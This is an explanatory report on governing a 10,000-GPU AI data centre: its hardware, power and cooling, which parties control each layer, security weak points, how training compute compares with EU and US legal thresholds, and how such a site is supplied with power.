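# Governing a 10,000-GPU data centre: power, physical design and security

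## What a 10,000-GPU data centre contains and who is responsible for it

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public records of such sites, counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialised AI hardware. The usual hardware is the GPU, a chip originally designed for computer graphics that now does the calculations for AI.

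Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, as it processes a large body of data. A large model takes thousands of GPUs weeks or months to train, and a fast network must join them into a cluster so they can work on one job. Once training is finished, anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Governing a data centre means deciding who may use it and for what, and being able to enforce those decisions. Laws and contracts are part of this. The rest depends on people who can cut the power, disconnect the network, check a delivery against an invoice or refuse someone entry, and who often work for different companies. A 10,000-GPU site is a useful example because it can train a model large enough to fall under AI law, yet it draws only about 20 megawatts, and a developer can rent all of it inside a building that someone else owns.

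### From chip to building

Our example site has about 10,000 GPUs and comes in two versions. In the H100 version, the owner has bought NVIDIA's H100, which normally comes eight to a server, so the site holds 1,250 servers. In the GB200 version, the owner has bought NVIDIA's newer GB200 in complete racks of 72 GPUs each. Reaching 10,000 GPUs takes 139 racks, so this version has 10,008.

Each GPU shares a package with stacks of very fast memory. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, network cards, local disks and a small separate computer called the baseboard management controller. Administrators can use this controller to monitor the server and switch it off and on even when its operating system has crashed. The servers sit in steel cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in a data hall. Dedicated links connect the GPUs within a server (or, in the GB200 version, within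 a whole rack), and a second kind of network runs between racks. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide*, a chip vendor's advice to its customers, separates this GPU traffic from the networks for storage, users and management.

The building also has to supply the racks with electricity. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes a chain that starts with a medium-voltage supply, typically 13.8 or 34.5 kilovolts. Transformers step the voltage down as close to the hall as possible, and overhead busways (enclosed metal bars that replace cables) carry the current to the racks. An uninterruptible power supply, essentially a room of batteries, keeps the power on after a grid failure until the backup generators start. Larger battery systems can absorb the surge in demand when a training job starts. At the rack, power supplies convert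 alternating current to direct current. AMD describes newer racks that do this once for the whole cabinet and pass 48 to 56 volts along a shared bar, so the servers don't need their own power supplies.

Nearly all of that electricity leaves the chips as heat. In the H100 version, fans push air through the servers and cooling units remove the heat from the air. In the GB200 version, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. According to ASHRAE, the liquid removes 85 per cent of the rack's heat and air removes the rest. A coolant distribution unit passes the heat to a loop that leads outdoors to dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. The loop can deliver water to the racks at up to 45°C and take it back at up to 65°C, which is hot enough for outside air to cool it without refrigeration in most climates. If the outside air gets too warm for that, a safeguard may slow the processors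 down, so hot weather can slow a training job even if nobody changes the software.

### Who owns which layer

Sometimes one company both owns and uses the hardware, as Meta does at its Prometheus site, but often the owner and user are different companies. In its records of large sites, Epoch AI lists Oracle as owner and OpenAI as user of Stargate Abilene, and Amazon as owner and Anthropic as user of New Carlisle. One owner may also serve several users, as Fluidstack does with Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 at Lake Mariner. Other firms may own the land, the building and the power line.

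An infrastructure provider is anyone who owns or operates the building, power, cooling, network or servers, as distinct from the developer who trains the model. Some providers, called colocation operators, rent out powered, cooled and guarded space for other people's servers. Cloud providers rent out the servers themselves. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on the provider's hardware.

| Party | Typically owns or runs | Can see | Can stop |
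|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Grid line and meter | Total power at the connection | The whole supply, within its contract and grid rules |
| Building owner | Land, shell, sometimes the main plant | Little beyond the state of the property | Access, under the terms of the lease |
| Colocation operator | Power and cooling plant, guards, doors | Power and temperature in the hall, visitors, deliveries | Power, cooling and entry for a given hall or rack |
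| Cloud provider | Servers, network, management controllers | Which customer has which servers, how busy they are, how much data moves | An account, a network link, any server |
| Developer | Code, training data, weights | The model and the training run | Its own job |
| Chip maker | Chip design, firmware, drivers | Orders, support requests | Further deliveries and updates |

The division of responsibility varies with the contract, but the parties with the most physical control over the site tend to know the least about what it computes, which matters for governance. A utility could cut the site's power without knowing whether it trains a model or renders films, while the developer knows what the model is but controls none of the plant that keeps it running. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes a related distinction between legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, ownership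 and compliance, and operational sovereignty, the ability to observe the compute, network and energy systems and act on them. Cruzes, a network engineer at Ciena writing in a personal capacity, is discussing regions and nations, but the distinction also applies to a single data hall.

The parties also have reasons to keep things from each other. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from sabotage, and operators need protection from malicious code that a tenant might run. An operator who looks closely enough to find malicious code may also see the data and weights that the other two want to protect.

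### A training job in a leased hall

Suppose a developer rents all 1,250 servers in the H100 version of the data centre from a cloud provider, which leases the hall from a colocation operator. The developer's own controls are good. Staff log in with hardware keys, only a few can read the model weights, the software encrypts every file on disk, and the developer's rules require training to stop if a test of the partly trained model reveals a dangerous ability.

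If a fault in the switchgear cuts the hall off from both the grid and the generators, every server stops when the batteries run down. The training job can then restart only from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training. The developer can limit the lost work by saving checkpoints more often, but the colocation operator's electricians must restore the power. A cooling failure has much the same result, as does an attack on the operational technology, the control systems that run the plant.

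Someone with a contractor's badge could wheel a server out through the loading bay without causing a failed login. The developer's software would record a dead machine, which is routine. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in dense AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly. Encryption would protect the files on the stolen disks as long as the keys were not in the same server, but it would not stop whoever has the eight GPUs from using them. Only a guard, a locked cage or a stock count would have stopped or revealed the theft, and the colocation operator and the cloud provider are responsible for those.

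Altered firmware is harder to notice than either. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a server and runs its components before the operating system loads. The management controller can install firmware, change start-up settings and control how the machine boots, all independently of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. The developer's security software runs above the firmware and relies on it for accurate information about the machine. The firmware may also have been altered before the developer rented the servers. Specialist firms called rack integrators assemble and test racks off site, and according to ASHRAE their work includes loading firmware and operating-system images. A developer who later rents the servers has probably never heard of the integrator.

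Confidential computing reduces how much a developer must trust the data centre's operator, because the processor works on data inside a hardware-protected area that even the operator should be unable to read. The developer must still trust the chip maker, and the technology doesn't protect against physical failures such as a blown transformer. Guo and Tomlinson accordingly limit their draft to the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology, the supply chain and the staff to separate work.

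### How large 10,000 GPUs is in 2026

The example site, at 20 megawatts, is tiny next to the largest campuses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns, has about 946 megawatts and Stargate Abilene about 824. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. The capacity figures are estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of the top two, but they are far too small to account for the gap between either of them and the example site.

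The example site is also small when measured in chips. Epoch AI converts each site's peak computing capacity into the number of H100s that would match it. By that measure, Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with about 760,000. The H100 version of the example site has a little over one per cent of Prometheus's capacity. The record has doubled roughly every seven months, but that trend rests on ten observations, and when Epoch AI added realistic errors to the data, its growth estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Some large sites pass 10,000 H100 equivalents while still under construction. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, had the equivalent of about 7,800 H100s in May 2025, 40,000 at the end of that year and 130,000 by February 2026.

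Sites that stay small are mostly missing from public data. Epoch AI includes a data centre if it will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A few still appear. Globaia, which republishes data from Epoch AI, lists xAI at QTS Atlanta with peak values of 11,470 and 17.3, apparently H100-equivalents and megawatts. QTS leases out data-centre space, so this looks like a real example of the leased hall.

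### The case for governing AI through hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reason for a regulator to care about buildings and chips, even though the harm would come from a model. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. Computing hardware is more like an ordinary physical good, because while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

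Sastry and colleagues base the argument on four properties of computing power. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips, an industrial building, heavy cooling and a power connection that requires permits. They are excludable because a person must possess a chip or rent it from someone who does, and the possessor can always disconnect the network or the power, so an intruder who breaks in over the internet loses access once the owner notices. Computing power is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, which is far easier than measuring the talent of a research team. Finally, few firms make the hardware. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces, and NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when the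 paper appeared.

Governments can use these properties to see who can build advanced models, steer capacity towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues see particular value in acting before a model exists. Training needs a large cluster, whereas one copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen chips, and a regulator is unlikely to find every copy once the weights have leaked.

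The main counterargument is that all of this erodes over time, and Sastry and colleagues make much of that case themselves. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, and better chips fit the same computation into fewer boxes. Some narrow models may be dangerous without needing much hardware. Controls give people a reason to smuggle chips, hide sites or build a separate supply chain. If developers learn to train well across many scattered sites, or on weaker chips, they will no longer need a large, visible cluster. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which models it runs, so somebody inside has to monitor the machines and report.

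The chips have spread beyond the famous campuses. Epoch AI estimates that its records cover 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. The remaining 15 million would fill 1,500 sites the size of the H100 example. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI searched for the largest sites first, and nobody has shown that the unrecorded chips sit in clusters of 10,000. Still, a regulator who watched only the sites in the ranking would miss most of the hardware.

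The four properties weaken to different degrees at 10,000 GPUs. Detectability weakens most, because a 20-megawatt hall in an ordinary commercial building is hard to spot by satellite, and a regulator would do better with grid applications, sales records and leases. The chips remain easy to count, but the count is less informative each year as algorithms improve. The concentration of chip makers gives governments leverage over new orders but much less over GPUs already installed. Excludability weakens least, because cutting the power stops even the most efficient algorithm, although the colocation operator needs a reason and the legal right to cut it.

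## Working out what the cluster can train and which rules it triggers

The number of GPUs at a site, their speed and how long a tenant will use them are enough to estimate the largest training run the tenant could complete. Laws on advanced AI rely on the same arithmetic. They give a model's developer extra duties if training the model takes more than a certain total number of operations, called a compute threshold. One operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, while a machine's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse, and a limit on the total has quite different effects from a limit on speed.

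### From GPUs to training compute

The formula has four factors:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s of each GPU × utilisation × seconds of running time

The peak is the number of operations a chip could do in a second if it never had to wait. It depends on how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number, because shorter numbers are faster to process, though less precise. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s and each GPU in a GB200 rack at about 2.5 × 10^15. These are rounded figures for "dense" arithmetic. Manufacturers also advertise a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. A buyer who uses that higher figure in the formula will usually underestimate the training time by half.

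Utilisation is the share of the GPUs' peak computing speed that goes into useful training work. GPUs lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or for results from other GPUs. The figures for the example site assume 40 per cent, but a plan for a real run should use utilisation measured on its own software and network.

At 40 per cent, the H100 version does 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. Dividing 10^25 by that rate gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The GB200 version, with 10,008 GPUs, does about 10^19 operations a second and needs about 12 days. The table gives the running time in days for two totals that matter in law.

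| Utilisation | H100, 10^25 FLOP | H100, 10^26 FLOP | GB200, 10^25 FLOP | GB200, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 | 386 | 15 | 154 |
| 40% | 29 | 289 | 12 | 116 |
| 50% | 23 | 231 | 9 | 93 |

Stoppages lengthen the schedule. If faults halt the job for a tenth of the time, 29 days of running take 32 calendar days.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The H100 version could do that much computation in 58 days, but it could not keep up with the largest developers for long. Belfield also describes a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as possible by 2030, which would take the H100 version nearly 1,600 years.

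### Laws that count the training run

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, July 2026 text). The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in that class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer using the H100 version would cross the threshold after about a month, but stopping after three weeks would not guarantee an exemption.

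California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. A developer could therefore come under the law in the first week of a 289-day run. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

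California's heavier duties depend on revenue as well as computation. They apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also regularly send the state summaries of how it has assessed the risks of using its models internally. A start-up that rented the example site for a 10^26 run would not have these duties unless its revenue was already that high.

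New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January 2026 sets the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law but is stricter on some points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

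Location matters more under the New York text, which covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If the example site were in New York, a developer that trained a 10^26 model there would seem to be covered even if all its customers were elsewhere. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in the state. The text exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI models, so the same cluster on a campus might create no duties.

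### Who has to comply

All three laws put these duties on the developer, which the European AI Act calls the model's "provider". In Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant chapter, the providers of models with systemic risk are the companies that put those models on the market. A company that only supplies power, space or servers is not a provider in this sense.

In California and New York, a company counts as a developer if it trained the model or initiated the training. Davis Wright Tremaine read the New York law as excluding companies that only host models developed by others. Hosting a finished model differs somewhat from renting out servers for training, but a tenant who designs and starts the training job fits the definition far better than the owner of the servers. A cloud provider that trains its own model in the hall is also a developer. It is harder to tell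 who the developer is when a provider's engineers run the whole training job for a customer, so the contract should specify which company will count the operations and file the reports.

Congress may replace the state rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. By the end of November, one of the bill's sponsors wanted more protective state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and the attempts to override state laws had so far been mainly executive measures not backed by a statute.

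The bill would also rely more on company size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer. The political newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* puts the top tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If those figures are right, a tenant's use of the example site alone could not put it in that tier. Using all 10,000 GPUs for three years comes to about 263 million GPU-hours, which would cost $10 billion only at $38 an hour, far above what such GPUs rent for.

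### A limit on the machine

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set reporting thresholds for both training runs and computing clusters. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training had to report its existence and location. The cluster rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a fast network.

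A machine threshold applies as soon as the cluster exists, whatever the tenant does with it. The duty falls on whoever has the hardware, so the cloud provider in a leased hall would have had to report even if it knew nothing about the tenant's model. The limit refers to the theoretical maximum, so utilisation is irrelevant. The number format matters a great deal, as the table shows for the example site.

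| Number format | H100 version, peak FLOP/s | Share of 10^20 | GB200 version, peak FLOP/s | Share of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^19 | 10% | 2.5 × 10^19 | 25% |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^19 | 20% | 5 × 10^19 | 50% |
| 4-bit | not supported | – | 1 × 10^20 | 100% |

The H100 version stays well below the limit in every format. The GB200 version reaches it in 4-bit arithmetic, at about 10^16 FLOP/s per GPU. At that rounded rate, 10,000 GPUs provide exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, and the eight extra GPUs in the last rack put the site just over the limit. The rounding is larger than that margin, so a regulator would need the exact specification. Even then, the owner could argue that 4-bit arithmetic is for running finished models and should not count towards training capacity. The regulator could reply that a theoretical maximum must mean the fastest format the chip offers.

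One remedy is to weight each operation by the bit length of the numbers it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, mentions one such measure, total processing performance, which the United States uses in its export rules. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. A GB200 GPU does four times as many operations per second in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, but each counts for a quarter as much, so its score is the same in both.

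Training-run thresholds have a milder version of the same problem. The Californian and New York definitions count integer or floating-point operations regardless of their bit length. At 40 per cent utilisation, the GB200 version of the cluster would pass 10^26 operations after 116 days of 16-bit training, or after 29 days if a developer could train in 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit model would not necessarily be more capable.

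### Computation after the main run

Developers usually keep training a model after the main run. They fine-tune it on a smaller, more specialised dataset, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. California and New York add this computation to the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by stopping the main run at 9 × 10^25 operations and treating later training as separate. Reinforcement learning is awkward to count because generating the attempts also uses computation. A developer who counted only the updates to the weights would report a smaller total than one who also counted the attempts.

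The rules are less clear when the second developer is a different company. Suppose a tenant of the H100 version downloads a model that someone else trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, then spends about nine days adding 3 × 10^24 of its own. The total is now just over 10^26, so the model appears to be a frontier model. But both state definitions of a frontier developer refer to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, and the tenant used very little. On that reading, the tenant is not a frontier developer.

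An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. The H100 version of the cluster would take 87 days to perform that many. The bill also required the main training run to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so it would have passed the cost test only at prices above $1.44 an hour. Under such a test, a fall in rental prices can take an otherwise identical model out of the law's scope.

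Running a finished model, known as inference, adds nothing to its training total. A tenant could fill the site with copies of one model for years and never approach a threshold, even though extra computation during inference can improve the model's answers. The laws apply to inference only if the model is already over the threshold. California then requires a large developer to assess the risks of using the model internally, and the New York text covers frontier models "operating" in the state. A New York site that ran only inference could therefore still bring the model's developer under that state's law.

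### Better algorithms and the direction of the threshold

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and the H100 version of the data centre could train it in 36 days. That training run would still be above the European threshold but far below the American ones.

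Whether regulators should respond by raising or lowering the threshold depends on its purpose. Belfield described a threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only the few companies training the largest models. Koopmanschap and Barten, who want to prevent dangerous abilities, argue that it has to fall as algorithms improve. Both arguments are sound on their own terms, but a single threshold cannot rise to cover only the largest developers while also falling to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

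California leans towards the first aim. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions still fit models and developers at the frontier. The legislature also found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further laws may be needed. Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold is "initial", and regulators should adjust it for better algorithms and more efficient hardware and supplement it with tests of what models can do.

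The choice of threshold matters a lot at 10,000 GPUs. The H100 version would take about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so in practice no single run there would cross that threshold. It would reach 10^24 in less than three days.

### One run across several sites

A developer can also split a training run across data centres. In ordinary training, GPUs exchange results at every step, which is hard to do over long distances. Low-bandwidth methods reduce the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results.

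Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the total under the European, Californian or New York rules, since they all count operations regardless of where they took place. If a developer used 2,500 H100s at each of four sites for 29 days, each site would contribute 2.5 × 10^24 operations and the model would still reach 10^25. The New York text defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so several companies that pooled their clusters might count as one developer.

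Splitting a training run helps an evasive developer by making the rules harder to enforce. Each of the four infrastructure providers could honestly report that its hardware had done only a quarter of the work, and none would have records of a run above the threshold. Someone would have to know that the four jobs belonged to the same model. A machine threshold that applies to each data centre separately is even weaker, because under the rescinded executive order an owner could have stayed below the limit by building two smaller clusters in different places.

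The longer connections would slow training. If they lowered utilisation from 40 to 30 per cent, the run would take 39 days, ten more than at 40 per cent. A developer with a strong reason to avoid attention could probably accept that delay.

### Proposals for lower limits and chip counts

Current proposals for international agreements would go much further than existing law. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which give thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would prohibit them above 10^24. Aguirre's proposal and that of Miotti and colleagues would prohibit them above 10^27 but require a licence from 10^25.

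Miotti and colleagues would also limit machines, requiring a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibiting those above 10^19. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 version is at the upper limit and the GB200 version is two and a half times that limit. Aguirre's proposed limits are both ten times higher. The example site would still need a licence under them, and the GB200 version could be prohibited if the regulator counted 4-bit operations.

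Scher and colleagues set the lowest hardware limit, with monitoring to begin at the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two of the 1,250 servers in the H100 version of the data centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, where Scher and colleagues would start to monitor training, and five years to reach 10^24, where they would prohibit it. The low limit makes more sense as a way to stop people from assembling a large cluster out of many small, unrecorded ones.

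Counting chips avoids arguments about utilisation, but each new product still needs a conversion factor. Measured by 16-bit speed, seven GB200 GPUs exceed 16 H100s, and a full rack of 72 is equivalent to 180 H100s. The regulator would have to keep a conversion table for chip types and defend its choice of number format.

The bigger difficulty is finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can pick out most undisguised facilities with about 10,000 H100s, because a small building with large cooling towers is unusual. They note that the estimate rests on a single analysis, and a leased hall would be harder to spot. Equipment for 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Enforcing a limit of 16 H100s would therefore depend mostly on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

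### Why thresholds are still useful as a first filter

Testing for dangerous abilities would be a more direct basis for regulation, but it can only be done once a model exists. Belfield points out that people often learn what a system can do only after it is trained, or even after it is released. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins. The threshold also spares the many developers who train small models from proving that those models are harmless. It keeps both advantages despite the problems with post-training and algorithms, provided nobody treats a model as safe just because it falls below the threshold.

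An infrastructure provider can also calculate an upper bound on a tenant's training compute without seeing the tenant's code, by assuming 100 per cent utilisation in the fastest format the chips support. At that rate the H100 version, using 8-bit arithmetic, needs at least 5.8 days to reach 10^25 operations and 58 days to reach 10^26. The GB200 version, using 4-bit arithmetic, needs at least 28 hours to reach 10^25 and 11.6 days to reach 10^26. A tenant who starts a new model on a lease shorter than the time for a given threshold cannot reach that threshold at that site.

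For a longer lease, the provider can ask the tenant for a written estimate of the run as part of its existing customer checks. It should add together consecutive leases by the same customer. It should also ask whether the job will start from an existing model or share its results with another site, because either can put a short job over the threshold and the lease calculation does not account for them.

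## Obtaining power and permission to use it

The people who approve a data centre's electricity supply are mostly utility engineers, grid regulators and air-quality officials. They first ask how many megawatts the site will draw at its peak. A developer who requests too little power has to slow the GPUs down or leave some idle, while one who requests too much pays for unused capacity and may face stricter rules.

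### The power budget

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw up to 7 megawatts. NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs take 5.6. Processors, memory, network cards and fans take most of the rest. A GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, and a full rack of 72 can draw about 120 kilowatts. The budget below adds another tenth of the server power for network switches and storage.

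| Line, in megawatts (rounded) | H100 version | GB200 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Rest of the servers or racks | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Network and storage | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| IT load | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| Cooling and electrical losses at a PUE of 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Whole facility | 16.8 | 22.0 |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT load. Each 0.1 increase in PUE adds 1.4 megawatts to the power demand of the H100 version and 1.8 to that of the GB200 version. At a PUE of 1.1, they would need 15.4 and 20.2 megawatts. At 1.5, which is common in older air-cooled buildings, they would need 21.0 and 27.5.

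Two things can make a PUE misleading. Fans inside a server count as IT load, so the PUE of an air-cooled hall understates the energy used for cooling. Operators also usually quote an annual average, but the grid connection has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre where the plan allowed 300 kilowatts for cooling and other plant for every 2.7 megawatts of computing. In summer, the plant sometimes briefly needed more.

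Meta's planning figures, from the same study, can be used to check the IT load. By those figures, 150 megawatts would support 108,000 H100s, or 13.9 megawatts per 10,000, so the 14-megawatt figure for the H100 version looks sound. The same 150 megawatts would support 86,000 GB200 GPUs at a reduced power limit or 74,000 at full power, which is 17.4 or 20.3 megawatts per 10,000. The GB200 figure of about 18 megawatts would therefore be some 2 megawatts too low for a tenant who wanted full power and as much networking and support equipment as Meta installed.

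### Choosing a power limit for each GPU

Operators can set a GPU's maximum power in software. Meta's planners used this to decide how many GPUs to buy for a fixed supply, and they wrote the problem as

cluster throughput = (total IT power ÷ IT power needed per GPU) × performance of each GPU

The power needed per GPU includes its share of server and network power, which stays the same when the GPU's own power limit falls. Lowering the limit makes room for more GPUs but slows each one, so the best setting is somewhere between the extremes.

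Meta's simulations put the best power limit near 1,000 watts per GPU. Lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced each GPU's performance by only 5 per cent, because during part of a training run the chip is waiting for memory or the network and extra power doesn't help. The lower limit left power for more GPUs, so the whole cluster did 9 per cent more work. At 900 watts, each GPU lost 12 per cent of its performance and the cluster's gain shrank to 6 per cent. Meta chose 960 watts, or 80 per cent of the maximum, and installed about 83,000 GPUs. This was slightly fewer than the power would have allowed, because of other constraints such as the capacity of the network switches.

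Measurements after installation showed that this was a little cautious. Ardestani and colleagues compared the meters in the racks' power supplies with an oscilloscope and with sensors further up the electrical system, and found that the meters read too high. After correcting for this, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, and performance on the expected workloads rose by about 2 to 3 per cent. Meta could not use all the spare power because it was unevenly spread and every GPU in a synchronised training job waits for the slowest. Some main switchboards had plenty of power left, while 13 per cent had less than 50 kilowatts.

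Our example site has a fixed number of GPUs, so a lower power limit per GPU would reduce the size of the connection it needs instead of making room for more chips. The GB200 version of the site needs about 19.1 megawatts at 960 watts per GPU and about 19.9 at 1,020 watts. According to Meta's figures, a GPU at 960 watts does about 4 per cent less work than one at 1,200. A developer who can get either 19 megawatts now or 22 in two years should probably take the 19 megawatts now.

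### Ways of supplying 20 megawatts

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives a timetable for a new site. On-site gas generators and batteries can supply the first buildings after about 24 months. The main transformer and high-voltage breaker follow at about 36 months, and grid power arrives after 48 to 60 months. The developer then keeps a smaller set of generators for emergencies.

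That timetable is for sites of 500 megawatts to 2 gigawatts, which need their own link to the high-voltage transmission network. The example site can use lower voltages. At 34.5 kilovolts, 22 megawatts requires a current of about 370 amperes, which one or two ordinary distribution circuits can carry. If the local substation has room, the wait may be much shorter than four years. If it doesn't, the site has to wait for an upgrade.

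| Supply | What decides the time to power | Main approvals | Main weakness | Who gains a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Spare capacity nearby | Utility study and connection contract | Grid failures, ordered cuts | Utility, grid operator and their regulators |
| Gas generators on site, with a grid connection | Delivery of generators, gas pipe | Air permit, planning consent | Local pollution, fuel price | Air regulator, gas supplier |
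| Batteries, with a grid connection | Delivery and fire approval | Planning and fire rules | Minutes or hours of energy | Fire authority |
| Gas and batteries, apart from the grid | Delivery of generators, gas pipe | Air permit, planning consent | No outside help when units fail | Air regulator, gas supplier |

Batteries are useful for getting through short outages, smoothing the fast load changes that training causes, and reducing the site's demand when the grid is short of power, but they can't be the main supply. Running the GB200 version for five minutes, which is long enough to start the generators, takes about 1.8 megawatt-hours, while running it for a whole day takes 528.

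A site off the grid avoids the connection queue but needs its own spare generators. Four 5.5-megawatt generators would power the GB200 version, and a careful operator would buy six so that one could fail while another was down for maintenance. Burning gas all year would emit close to 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at roughly half a tonne per megawatt-hour. Neighbours are more likely to object to the noise and the smog-forming nitrogen oxides than to the carbon dioxide.

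A customer that can temporarily cut its power use may get power sooner. Ghosh and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a large cloud facility cut its power use by 25 per cent for three hours and still met its service guarantees. The GB200 version could save about 3.6 megawatts, including cooling, by lowering the power of each GPU from 1,200 to 900 watts. This would reduce the site's power use by 16 per cent and its performance by 12 per cent, and the training job would keep running.

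### The gas turbines in Memphis

The best-known dispute over on-site generation is about Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The company installed its first 100,000 GPUs faster than the local utility could supply power for them, and brought in gas turbines on trailers to make up the difference. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, whose combined capacity it estimated at about 420 megawatts. None had an air permit, though xAI had applied in January for one covering 15 turbines.

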